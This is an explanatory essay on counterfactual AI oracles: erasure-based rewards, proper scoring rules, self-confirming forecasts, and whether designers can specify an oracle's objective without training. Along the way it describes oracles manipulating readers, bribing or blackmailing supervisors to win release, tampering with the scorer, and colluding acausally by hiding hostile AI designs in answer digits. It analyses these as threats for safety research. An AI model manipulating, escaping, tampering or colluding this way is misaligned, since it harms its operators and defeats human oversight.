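# Writing down an AI oracle's objective without training: what the assumption secures and why it is hard to meet

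## Oracles, objectives and training: the background

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended action is to answer questions, rather than, for example, to run machinery or spend money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion took place. If a very capable system could do great harm by acting, one that only answers questions looks like a way to get the knowledge without the danger.

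One refinement, the counterfactual oracle, has an objective that rewards only answers nobody reads, so the system gains nothing by influencing a reader. The argument for its safety assumes that the oracle maximizes exactly the objective its designers wrote down. Current machine learning does not guarantee this, because developers train a system on data, and whatever aim it ends up with results from that training.

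### Why an answer is also an act

Suppose lenders and suppliers have come to trust an oracle's business forecasts, and someone asks it whether a certain manufacturer will go bankrupt within the year. If nobody heard a forecast, the firm would have perhaps a one in ten chance of failing. The oracle announces that the firm will almost certainly fail. Banks then call in their loans, suppliers demand cash in advance, and customers who worry about warranties go elsewhere. The firm fails because of these reactions, so the forecast was accurate but also caused the failure.

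Robert Merton named this pattern the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, adds that even an entrepreneur who understands self-fulfilling forecasts has reason to hold back when a trusted body predicts a recession, because others will believe the prediction. A forecast can also defeat itself. If the warning frightened the manufacturer's owners into raising new capital and the firm survived, the oracle would look wrong even though its warning was sound when given. Levmore concludes that a forecaster's skill can be judged only when the prediction is unknown or ignored, or when the event would have happened anyway, so the best test is a "black box" with no announcements. The counterfactual oracle rests on much the same idea, though Levmore is writing about investors.

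For a system that optimizes an accuracy score, the influence of its answers becomes an incentive, and a little arithmetic with invented numbers is enough to see it. Let the oracle report a probability p that the firm will fail. Let the designers penalize it by the squared difference between p and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. If the report matches the true probability, the expected penalty is

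p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Now suppose that a report of 10 percent keeps the lenders calm, and the firm then has a 10 percent chance of failing, while a report of 95 percent leads them to withdraw credit, which makes failure 95 percent likely. Either report is correct once the lenders have heard it. The expected penalty is 0.09 for the calm report and 0.0475 for the alarming one, because a nearly certain bankruptcy is easier to predict than a doubtful one. An oracle that minimizes the penalty and understands how lenders react will therefore choose the alarming report, even if it has no desire to harm the firm. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that judging answers by predictive accuracy rewards those that make the world more predictable, and that influencing the world in this way can be very dangerous even when the prediction does not come true.

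Stronger containment does not remove the problem. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume perfect "boxing", meaning that the system can affect the world only through its answers. They point out that a sufficiently skilled oracle might still use those answers to feign benevolence, to bribe or blackmail its supervisors, or to steer events by small steps towards its own release. They model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices as moves between states that carry rewards. The oracle starts in a state where someone has just asked it a question, and it picks one output from a list. Most outputs lead to an uneventful end, but at least one, labelled e, leads to escape and the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximizing oracle picks e.

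That conclusion follows directly from the set-up, so the argument depends on the premise that an output like e exists, which Armstrong and O'Rourke describe as deliberately pessimistic. Their evidence for it is slight. It comes from informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, the supervisor, to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. Those games show that people can sometimes persuade other people. The bankruptcy example requires a weaker assumption, because the harm can occur without anyone releasing anything.

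### How a machine-learning system gets its aims

Designers use "objective" to mean a formula or instruction that defines what counts as doing well. A formula that measures how badly a system has done is called a loss, and one that measures how well it has done is called a reward. The squared penalty above is a loss, and its negative would serve as a reward.

A classical chess program literally optimizes a written formula. Its programmers write an evaluation function that gives any position a numerical score, with a set number of points for each type of piece and an adjustment for the king's safety. They also write a search routine that lists the legal moves, the possible replies, and so on to some depth. The routine evaluates the position at the end of each line and works back to the move that leads to the highest score against the opponent's best play. Because the search uses the evaluation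 function directly at every move, a programmer who halves the value of a rook will make the program give up rooks more readily, without showing it any examples.

A neural network comes about in another way. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters; call them θ, and write f(x; θ) for the network's answer to question x. To train a bankruptcy forecaster, developers collect past cases in which they know the outcome y, and compute the average loss over all of them:

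L(θ) = average of (f(x; θ) − y)².

Gradient descent, the usual procedure, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect L. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce L, using θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. In both cases, the formula for the loss or reward is part of the training code, where it determines how the parameters change, and is not copied into the network. Developers could delete the formula after the last step, and the network would still give the same answers.

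A low loss shows that the network answered well on the data, but not what produces those answers. Two forecasters could, for example, work differently. One estimates each firm's prospects from its accounts. The other looks for whatever report will earn the best score, including reports that would come true because they were made. On records of past bankruptcies, which no new answer can change, the two may give identical reports and so incur identical losses. Their reports diverge only once lenders begin to act on them, because a report can then affect whether a firm goes bankrupt.

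*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* sets out the terms that researchers use for this gap. Gradient descent searches for a system that does well on the designers' objective, and for sufficiently complex tasks the system it finds may itself search or plan towards an objective. This learned objective, which the survey calls a "mesa objective", must produce good behaviour on the training data, or gradient descent would not have selected it, but away from that data it can produce any behaviour. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the learned objective to match the written one. Outer alignment is the problem of writing an objective that captures what people want. The survey also records a disagreement about whether the definition should refer to optimization at all, since nobody yet understands optimization well. It is also far from obvious that every trained network has something worth calling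 an aim.

Where a system does learn a goal, the training rewards may be consistent with more than one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals consistent with those rewards the "training-compatible goal set" and starts from the expectation that the agent will learn one of them. To simplify, the paper assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set.

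Any system that plans needs a world model, the part that represents how the world works and predicts what follows from an action. The chess program also has an advantage here, because its programmers can write out the world model in full as the rules of the game. Nobody can write out the rules by which creditors lose confidence, so an oracle for business questions would have to learn that part from data. Some existing systems combine a learned world model with explicit search. MuZero, a game-playing system that the *Review* describes, plans in this way and mastered Atari games as well as Go, chess and shogi. Learning how the world works is, at least in principle, separate from learning what to aim at, so an oracle could learn a great deal about the world and still take its objective directly from its designers.

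### Three meanings of "we can specify the objective"

Someone who says that designers can specify an oracle's objective may mean only that they can state the formula. For narrow questions they often can. If the question is whether a firm will file for bankruptcy by 31 December, a computer can look up the answer in a public register and calculate the squared penalty. There is no such answer to look up if the question is whether the firm is well run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict their counterfactual oracle to questions about things that people can specify carefully and fully, because an automatic system has to work out the score.

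A stronger claim is that the finished system will optimize that formula, both in situations that resemble its training data and in unfamiliar ones. Careful drafting of the formula cannot establish this, because the claim is about the machine. It might still be true of a trained system if someone had a training method reliable enough to solve inner alignment.

The strongest claim is that the system will optimize the formula from the first question onwards, before any training on it, as the chess program does after the change to its rooks. Direct specification, as used here, means making a system optimize a written objective without training it on examples or rewards for that objective. Other training is allowed, including whatever the world model requires. The chess program meets all three standards. The trained bankruptcy forecaster meets the first, may or may not meet the second, and fails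 the third because it was trained on its objective.

The timing of an oracle's objective matters because a method that needs data can install only objectives for which there are data. A formula that rewards the oracle once in a million questions is no harder to write than one that rewards it every time, and a machine that optimized formulas directly would handle both. But training would include almost no examples of the rare reward. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered a thousand dollars in prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. A commenter there, apparently the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, observed that which objectives designers can choose depends heavily on how they expect to solve inner alignment, and that a solution which needs training data constrains the choice a good deal.

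The same contest shows how easily a writer can move from describing the formula to describing the machine. Armstrong requires his oracles to be "episodic", where an episode is a single question, its answer and the scoring of that answer. The oracle must run for one episode at a time, receive its reward by the end of the episode, be asked no further questions before then, and be motivated only to do well in that episode. Operators can meet all but the last requirement by scheduling. The last concerns the system's motivation, and a system that meets it is usually called myopic.

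Myopia matters because an oracle that also cared about next year's scores could answer this year's question about the manufacturer in a way that makes next year's questions easier. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about a series of answers that are each harmless alone but together let the oracle escape. BoMAI, a theoretical design that the *Review* summarizes, also depends on myopia. It seeks no power in the outside world because it cares about reward only until the episode ends, and no information can leave its box before then. A timetable limits when rewards arrive, but whether the system cares about what happens afterwards is again a question of inner alignment.

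### How the assumption entered the oracle literature

Early work on oracles focused on control. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) observe that machines can probably surpass human intelligence, and that a superintelligent system with flawed goals could do enormous damage. They consider oracles as one narrow response, criticize various methods of controlling them, and find that even this restricted kind of AI poses considerable challenges.

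In a paper five years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke turned from restraining the oracle to choosing its reward. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, still relies on restriction, because it can only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. The other, the counterfactual oracle, may say anything but earns a reward only when a random event hides its answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a solution for the hardest case will also cover easier ones. They are much less pessimistic about its aim. Their model assumes that the oracle maximizes the reward they have written, and the paper offers no method for building one that does.

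In the comments on the *Contest*, a participant who is apparently Hubinger said the counterfactual oracle works only if designers can directly specify what a model will optimize for, without training data for that objective. He called this a "(very) strong assumption" but was willing to grant it for the sake of argument.

The later dispute is about whether training would produce a machine that maximizes the written reward. A critic can doubt that it would and still accept every conclusion about how such a machine would behave. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restated the design in machine learning terms, where randomly hiding answers became a rule for choosing training data. A proof about what a maximizer would do was then no longer enough to establish how the trained system would behave.

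## The counterfactual oracle: how the written objective removes the reason to manipulate

If operators always switched an oracle off before reading its answer, it could gain nothing from a reader's reaction. It would also have no reason to answer well, because it would get no reward for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rorke start from this safe but useless design. Their counterfactual oracle is still switched off early for most questions, but on a few randomly chosen occasions a machine checks the answer in the reader's place and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

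### From the question to the reward

Suppose the manufacturer's owners want a forecast of next year's profit, F. They define F as a named line of the published accounts, so that a computer can look it up later. The oracle then answers with a number, o.

A random device determines whether anyone reads that number. With a small probability ε, it triggers the erasure event E, and nobody ever sees o. An automatic system stores o, waits for the accounts to appear, records the profit as f and rewards the oracle with a score S(f, o) for accuracy, which ends the episode. With probability 1 − ε, there is no erasure, and the operators immediately shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read o.

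The whole reward fits in one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The oracle has to choose o without knowing which case it is in. If it knew that people were going to read the answer, every answer would earn the same zero, so it would have no reason to manipulate them and no reason to be accurate.

Under this rule, the oracle no longer gains by giving the escape output e, which led to release and the highest possible reward in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. If people read e, the oracle's episode is already over and its reward is fixed at zero, and if the device erases e, nobody reads it and so it can't persuade anyone. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a "twin network", a diagram with one copy of the world in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends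 only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

Automatic scoring can be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. The operators would then have to pay for a trial even though they will never see the oracle's prediction of its result. But the design sets no limit on the length of an answer, so the operators can ask m questions at once and set the reward to I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)), which lets one erasure cover them all.

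### Scores that pay for an honest forecast

The score S has to reward the oracle most for answering truthfully. Statisticians call a score like this a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability distribution she believes, and as strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. One example is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers use the same formula, with its sign reversed, as a loss when they train large language models.

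The oracle in the profit example reports a single number, so Armstrong and O'Rourke use a narrower definition. For them, a scoring rule is proper if its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. They build such rules from any function g that is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that its graph always curves upwards:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

The right-hand side is the height, at F, of the line that touches the graph of g at o. Because the line is straight, its expected height over all possible profits equals its height at the expected profit, m. Every line that touches an upward-curving graph lies below the graph except at the point of contact. The expected score therefore cannot exceed g(m), and it equals g(m) only if the line touches the graph at m, which means o = m.

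If g(o) = o², then S_g = 2Fo − o². If the profit F is equally likely to be 2 or 10, its expected value is 6. A report of 6 then has an expected score of 36, compared with 35 for a report of 5 and 32 for a report of 8. Subtracting F² from S_g gives the squared penalty −(F − o)². If the oracle cannot influence F, this subtraction does not change which report it chooses.

Other measures of accuracy can produce different answers. Suppose the profit will be 0 with probability 0.6 and 15 with probability 0.4, which again makes the expected profit 6. An oracle that minimizes the average distance between forecast and outcome will report 0, because the average distance is 6 for a report of 0 and 7.2 for a report of 6. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews a theorem by Leonard Savage that, under mild conditions, identifies all the scores that make the expected value a best report.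 They are essentially the family S_g, up to terms that do not depend on the forecast.

A rule that works for one question may also fail on another that looks similar. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the operators ask which value of some quantity X is most likely, and how likely it is. The oracle names a value x and a probability o, and F is 1 if X turns out to equal x and 0 otherwise. If g is increasing, S_g works, because an honest report on x has an expected score of g(P(X = x)), which is largest for the most likely value. For example, if g(o) = o² and three values have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, honest reports on them have expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first.

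The squared penalty gives the opposite result. The penalty for an honest report is now p(1 − p), which is 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16 for the three values, so the oracle names the least likely one. The F² term no longer drops out of the comparison, because the oracle's choice of x determines F.

### Why the best answer ignores the readers

To find the answer that maximizes R, write 𝔼 for an expected value, to keep it apart from the erasure event E. If the answer cannot affect the random draw, the expected reward for answering o is

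𝔼(R | o) = ε · 𝔼[S_g(F, o) | E, o] + (1 − ε) · 0.

The second term is zero whatever the readers do. For the first, the formula for S_g gives

𝔼(R | o) = ε · [g(o) + (𝔼(F | E, o) − o) · g′(o)].

The quantity 𝔼(F | E, o) is the expected profit, given that the device erased the answer and that the answer was o. In general it might depend on o. But when nobody reads the answer, the answer cannot change what lenders or customers do, and so

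𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o.

This is the step where the proof uses independence. It replaces a quantity that the oracle might have influenced with a fixed number, and the argument about touching lines then applies, with m = 𝔼(F | E). The best answer is

o = 𝔼(F | E),

the profit to expect if nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states the same independence condition for an oracle that merely predicts its next observation, with the proviso that no information leaks.

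The erasure probability ε multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect which answer is best. A perfect maximizer of R gives the same forecast whether the device erases half its answers or one in a million. The operators have reason to make erasure rare because they cannot use erased answers.

The answer 𝔼(F | E) is a conditional expectation, the average profit in cases where erasure occurs. It can be read as what would have happened without the forecast only if the erasure draw is unrelated to the firm's fortunes. If the operators erased answers mainly in quiet weeks, when they could spare them, the oracle would forecast profits for firms that people ask about in quiet weeks.

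### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference between the two situations with a small simulation of 26 fictional companies, numbered i = 1 to 26. If nobody sees the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people see it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the oracle's prediction.

The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes the company's identity as input and outputs a predicted profit. It learns only from erased episodes, and its squared error in those episodes falls to zero during training. Its error stays above zero in episodes where people read the forecast, because it predicts what profits would be if they had not read it.

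Company 20, for example, earns 6 if the forecast stays hidden, and a well-trained oracle predicts 6. When people see that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast that came true after publication would have to satisfy

o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o,

which gives o = 10.5. An oracle that cared about accuracy in read episodes would choose 10.5, because profits in this model contain no element of chance and that forecast has no error at all. Even a forecaster with no designs on anyone would drift there if it kept replacing its prediction with the last published result, from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, and on towards 10.5.

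A company that would earn b without a forecast earns 1.3b after the oracle publishes b. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error in read episodes settles at about 19.1. This error results from the design, so it remains even when the network has learned its task perfectly.

The proof depends on nobody reading the scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat S_g with g(o) = o² and the squared penalty as interchangeable because the oracle has no influence over F². That holds when the question is fixed and the answer is erased, but not when the forecast is published. For published forecasts about company 20, the penalty would be lowest at 10.5, while S_g would equal 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as the forecast rises. An oracle maximizing S_g would therefore predict the largest profit it could express.

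The experiment provides only limited evidence about manipulation. The proof concerns an ideal agent that compares every possible answer by its expected reward, which the network does not do. The network's input contains no information about readers, none of its training examples shows what happens when people react, and gradient descent only fits its output to the hidden profits. It therefore could not have learned to manipulate anyone under any reward. The experiment confirms that training on erased episodes can yield 𝔼(F | E) in a simple case, but it does not test whether a capable planner would avoid manipulating its readers.

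### Self-confirming predictions and the charge of answering the wrong question

A self-confirming prediction comes true because people know of it. It is also called a fixed point, because the outcome after the announcement equals the one announced. For company 20, 10.5 is such a prediction. Self-confirming predictions may have little to do with the facts people wanted to learn.

*Predicting perverse donors* illustrates this with a rich donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000, is willing to give up to £2,000,000, and asks the recipient to predict the gift. If the donor tears up the cheque and gives one pound less than the prediction, only a prediction of zero can come true. If he gives one pound more, up to his maximum, only a prediction of £2,000,000 can. The amount on the original cheque is irrelevant in both cases. No prediction can be accurate if the donor gives one pound more than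 any prediction up to £1,999,999 but nothing for a higher one. A self-confirming prediction is sure to exist if the outcome varies smoothly with the prediction and stays within fixed limits.

According to the post, donors are rarely so sensitive to forecasts, and in practice the outcome with a prediction is often close to the outcome without one. But a forecast can change the outcome a lot if it changes what people try to do. In the post's more realistic example, a capable AI predicts that a profitable company will make zero profit, and the owner closes it in response. This resembles the bankruptcy forecast, except that the owner reacts instead of the lenders.

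There can also be several self-confirming predictions at once. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports p, the run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI reports a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run, that becomes the actual chance. The expected squared penalty is 0.09 for both the 10 and 90 percent reports, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the outcome in which the bank probably survives. The AI can lower the expected penalty further by overstating the chance of a run. A report of 100 percent makes the run 94.6 percent likely and has an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest possible. The AI that minimizes the penalty therefore announces that a run is certain, which is harmful and slightly false.

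Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such dishonesty is the norm when forecasts affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions about that effect, the report with the highest expected score almost never matches the forecaster's own belief, unless the report is at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, some scores bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Erasure avoids the problem because it scores only forecasts that have no influence.

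The counterfactual oracle thus gives readers a forecast for circumstances that no longer hold once they have read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes otherwise describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what they come to believe. It favors asking what will happen once someone has read the answer, and accepts that this question usually has several self-consistent answers. It also grants that choosing among them "is an act", which is the kind of influence erasure is meant to remove.

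How much the objection matters depends on the use. An investor who wants to know what company 20 will earn after publication needs 7.8, but the oracle's answer is 6, and the investor can't correct it without knowing how strongly the market responds to forecasts. For warnings, an answer about the world in which nobody reads it is often the right one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies, because they hope to prevent what they hear about. By that standard, a warning that leads the manufacturer's owners to raise new capital is a success. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

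### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation is short because it assumes much of what its conclusion needs. Armstrong and O'Rourke state some premises openly, such as a scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, and leave others implicit in the formula for R. The table lists each premise and what goes wrong if it fails.

| Premise | Consequence if it fails | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
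| Nothing that happens in a read episode counts for the oracle | Influencing readers can pay | The objective |
| Later episodes do not count for the oracle | It can gain by shaping later questions or winning its release | The objective |
| The score refers to the true outcome F | A falsified record is worth as much as a correct answer | The objective |
| The scoring rule is proper for the question | The best answer differs from 𝔼(F \| E) | The drafting of the formula |
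| The answer cannot tamper with the automatic scorer | The oracle can raise its score without being accurate | The equipment |
| Nobody learns an erased answer | F depends on o again | The equipment |
| The erasure draw is random, and neither o nor the firm's fortunes affect it | The oracle can steer the draw, or the forecast describes an unrepresentative set of cases | The equipment |
| Operators shut the oracle down before reading | Readers' reactions can still affect its reward | The operators' conduct |
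| Operators do not put an erased question to a second oracle | The first oracle forecasts a world in which people read the second answer | The operators' conduct |

Engineers can examine the scorer, the random device and the operators' routine without knowing how the oracle works inside. They cannot check the premises about the objective this way, because those premises concern what the oracle pursues.

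In the first row, the reward in read episodes has to be constant, and zero is the natural choice. If the oracle cannot influence the draw, a fixed reward of 5 for every read answer would leave the best answer unchanged, but a reward that varied even slightly with the readers' behaviour would change it. If the oracle can influence the draw, the amount also matters. Under the squared penalty an erased answer gets a negative score, so the oracle would do better by having its answer read, even for a reward of zero.

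The second row is the myopia requirement, which the shutdown cannot secure. An oracle whose objective included events after its own shutdown would still have a reason to write answers that influence its readers.

The third row depends on the difference between actual and recorded profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the reward in terms of F, the actual profit, but the automatic system calculates it from f, the profit it has recorded. The two are normally equal. But suppose the oracle found an answer that, when the scoring computer processed it, caused the computer to record whatever profit the oracle had predicted. An oracle that pursued S(f, o) would use that answer unless the scorer were tamper-proof, whereas one that pursued S(F, o) would not need this safeguard, because the answer would leave the actual profit unchanged.

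The last row needs a rule for the operators because, when they lose an answer they wanted, they will be tempted to ask another oracle. The first oracle can foresee this, so its forecast 𝔼(F | E₁), where E₁ is the erasure of its own answer, takes account of how people will respond to the second oracle's answer. The operators want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the forecast for a world in which both answers stay hidden.

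### How exact the objective has to be

Suppose an oracle's actual objective is almost R but gives a small weight w to what happens in read episodes. How small must w be for the safety argument to hold in practice? The following figures are illustrative and don't come from a published source.

Let the oracle have one manipulative answer available. In a read episode that answer brings about something worth 1 to the oracle. In an erased episode it costs the oracle 1 in score, because it is less accurate than the honest answer. With erasure probability ε, manipulation pays if

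w · (1 − ε) · 1 > ε · 1, that is, if w > ε / (1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 the threshold is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, so an oracle that gives read episodes just over one percent of the weight it gives erased ones will manipulate its readers. The threshold is this low because read episodes are 99 times as common as erased ones, which multiplies whatever weight they have. If the device erases one answer in a thousand, the threshold falls to about 0.001, and at one in a million it is about a millionth. The threshold also falls as the gain from manipulation rises. With ε = 0.01 and a gain of 100 instead of 1, it is about 0.0001.

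A threshold exists here only because the oracle must choose between one honest and one manipulative answer. With a numerical forecast it can shade its answer by degrees, and then every positive weight has some effect. Return to company 20, and let the oracle minimize its squared error in erased episodes plus w times its squared error in read ones. The honest counterfactual answer is 6 and the self-confirming answer is 10.5. The oracle's best forecast lies between them:

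o = 6 + 4.5 · a / (ε + a), where a = 0.16 · w · (1 − ε).

| Erasure probability ε | w = 0 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.01 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.01 | 6.62 |
| 0.01 | 6.00 | 6.07 | 6.62 | 10.23 |
| 0.0001 | 6.00 | 8.77 | 10.24 | 10.50 |

With w = 1, the oracle's objective is accuracy in every episode. If the device erases half of the oracle's answers, the forecast still stays fairly close to 6. If the device erases one in ten thousand, even a weight of one percent brings the forecast almost all the way to the self-confirming answer. Only the column for w = 0, which the proof describes, is unaffected by how rare erasure is.

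More frequent erasure would make small errors in the objective less dangerous, but the operators would lose more of the answers they asked for. The extra erasure also helps only where manipulation would lower the oracle's accuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that an oracle with freedom over its phrasing may use it to make its answer come true. Suppose the automatic scorer checks only the number in a written forecast, and the oracle can surround the correct number with either calm or alarming words. Both versions then score the same when the device erases them, so any weight above zero is enough to make the oracle prefer the manipulative one.

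## Dangers that remain when the objective is exactly as written

If w is zero, the oracle's only aim is to maximize R = I_E · S(F, o) for the current question, and some worries become weaker. In the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a post by Michaël Trazzi, a commenter asks why anyone assumes that operators can shut the oracle down, since it has to run for at least a short while and could use that time to copy itself elsewhere. But this oracle scores zero in a read episode whether or not a copy survives, and later episodes do not count towards R. A copy could help it only by raising the score in an erased episode.

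### Routes other than the answer

That exception matters because the proof compares only answers and relies on Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that the oracle is perfectly boxed. A real oracle runs on a computer, and if it is capable enough, it might exploit a hardware fault or gain access to a network. Such an act could still affect the profit F even when the answer is hidden.

For the firm whose profit is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the honest forecast of 6 gives the oracle an average squared penalty of 16. If the oracle could get into the firm's systems and ensure that it earned exactly 0, it could forecast 0 and receive no penalty. Under S_g with g(o) = o², ruining the firm this way would lower the oracle's score, because a guaranteed profit of 0 earns a score of 0, while the honest forecast earns 36 on average. Guaranteeing a profit of 10 would instead raise the score to 100. Both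 scoring rules reward the same honest forecast, but they give the oracle incentives to interfere in different ways.

Erasure does not protect against this, because the interference raises the oracle's score in exactly the episodes that count. The commenter on Trazzi's post objects that designs like this depend on "winning a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligent opponent, and would prefer proposals that remove the reason for the contest. Another participant answers that this describes AI safety as a whole. The counterfactual oracle design removes the reason to manipulate readers, but it relies on the box to block every other kind of interference.

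A different formula might work better. A comment under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, apparently by Wei Dai himself, proposes a system that minimizes its true loss while acting as if it had no influence on the value it predicts, even if it does. Dai calls this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wonders whether training could produce it. Specifying the objective directly would remove that doubt, but the designers would still have to define, inside a learned world model, what the firm's profit would have been if the oracle had done nothing except answer.

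### Asking again after an erasure

The rule against putting an erased question to a second oracle is probably hard to keep. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, points out that operators will want answers to all their questions and so are likely to repeat them, perhaps in other words or in smaller parts. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected, so a hidden forecast of a firm's profit may partly reach investors through a published forecast of its dividend.

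For example, Company 20 earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle and publishing its answer of 6, the first oracle predicts this and reports 7.8. If they instead keep asking oracles until they get an answer, x, that they are allowed to read, every oracle in the chain predicts a profit of 4.2 + 0.6x. They all face the same problem and so give the same answer, which must be 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x. This happens even though the random device works perfectly and each oracle's objective covers only its own episode.

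In a sample entry for his *Contest*, Armstrong has the programmers wait a month after an erasure before they ask any oracle the question again. The oracle's answer depends on whether it predicts that they will wait. If it assigns a 10 percent chance to their breaking the promise to wait and publishing a second answer of 6, its forecast rises from 6 to 6.18, so a small lapse does little damage. Participants in the contest suggested "erasure insurance", which would make waiting easier by compensating clients who lose their answers.

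### Several oracles at once

Even operators who restrain themselves cannot restrain a competitor. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own answer stayed hidden but people read the other oracle's. If either answer is not self-confirming, the other oracle has an incentive to adjust its own, so the two can settle only on a self-confirming prediction.

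Hudson and Treutlein give no numbers, but company 20 can illustrate the argument. An oracle that ignores its rival answers 6. One that expects the rival to publish 6 answers 7.8, one that expects 7.8 answers 8.88, and the next step gives 9.53. After k steps the answer is

x_k = 10.5 − 4.5 · 0.6ᵏ,

which approaches the self-confirming value of 10.5. Nobody has to publish anything along the way, because each oracle can work through the steps before it answers.

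The rival's answer will sometimes vanish too. If the two erasure draws are independent and each has probability ε, the answer on which both oracles settle satisfies

x = (1 − ε)(4.2 + 0.6x) + 6ε.

This gives 7.29 for ε = 0.5 and 10.39 for ε = 0.01. If one draw determines whether both answers are hidden, each oracle's answer is hidden only when the other's is too, and both report 6. A commenter on Dai's post therefore attributes the problem to the oracles not sharing a random number generator.

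Designers could also write the joint event into the objective and pay the oracle only if both answers stay hidden:

R = I_E₁ · I_E₂ · S(F, o).

With independent draws at ε = 0.01, this happens once in ten thousand rounds, and the best answer is 6 again. The repair fails if the competitor never hides its answers, because the reward is then always zero and the oracle has no reason to be accurate. It is also unclear which systems should count. Hudson and Treutlein mention the flash crash, in which existing trading software produced a self-fulfilling prophecy, and asset bubbles, which people can create without any software.

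Asking about a world in which the oracle does not exist works no better. People in that world would still want an answer, so they would build another oracle, and the forecast would have to include that oracle's answer. A world in which nobody can build oracles avoids this regress but is very different from ours. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that asking about such a world might still yield useful alignment research, though not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. One commenter prefers a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read them, which is closer to the real one.

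The same difficulty can arise inside a single project. Hubinger's contest entry asks an oracle to predict the answer a person would give after consulting the oracle on subquestions. Dai worried that the oracle might answer the subquestions in ways that make the person more predictable. Hubinger replied that, if designers can specify the objective directly, they can reward the oracle only when all the subquestions are erased as well. Dai pointed out that, in that event, people would have to work through the whole tree of subquestions by hand. If each question leads to three others and the tree is ten levels deep, the bottom level alone has 59,049 questions. People would run out of resources, so the oracle would be predicting their failure to produce an answer.

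Another participant noted that, without the joint condition, an oracle that truly minimizes the written loss can do so simply by answering every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that very argument. The person then repeats it, so the prediction is perfect.

### Deals between oracles

Besides adjusting to each other, two oracles might help each other at the operators' expense without exchanging a message. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) defines acausal trade as a deal between two agents that cannot interact causally.

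*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, also by Armstrong, describes how such a deal could work. Each oracle hides the design of a hostile AI in the least significant digits of its answer. Whenever the device erases the first oracle's answer, people will probably still read the second's and may build what it describes. The hostile AI then arranges for the first oracle to get the highest possible reward, and the second oracle benefits in the same way when the roles are reversed. Let G be what an oracle gains if the other's message succeeds, and c the score it loses if both answers are erased. Each oracle does better under the deal if

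(1 − ε) · G > ε · c.

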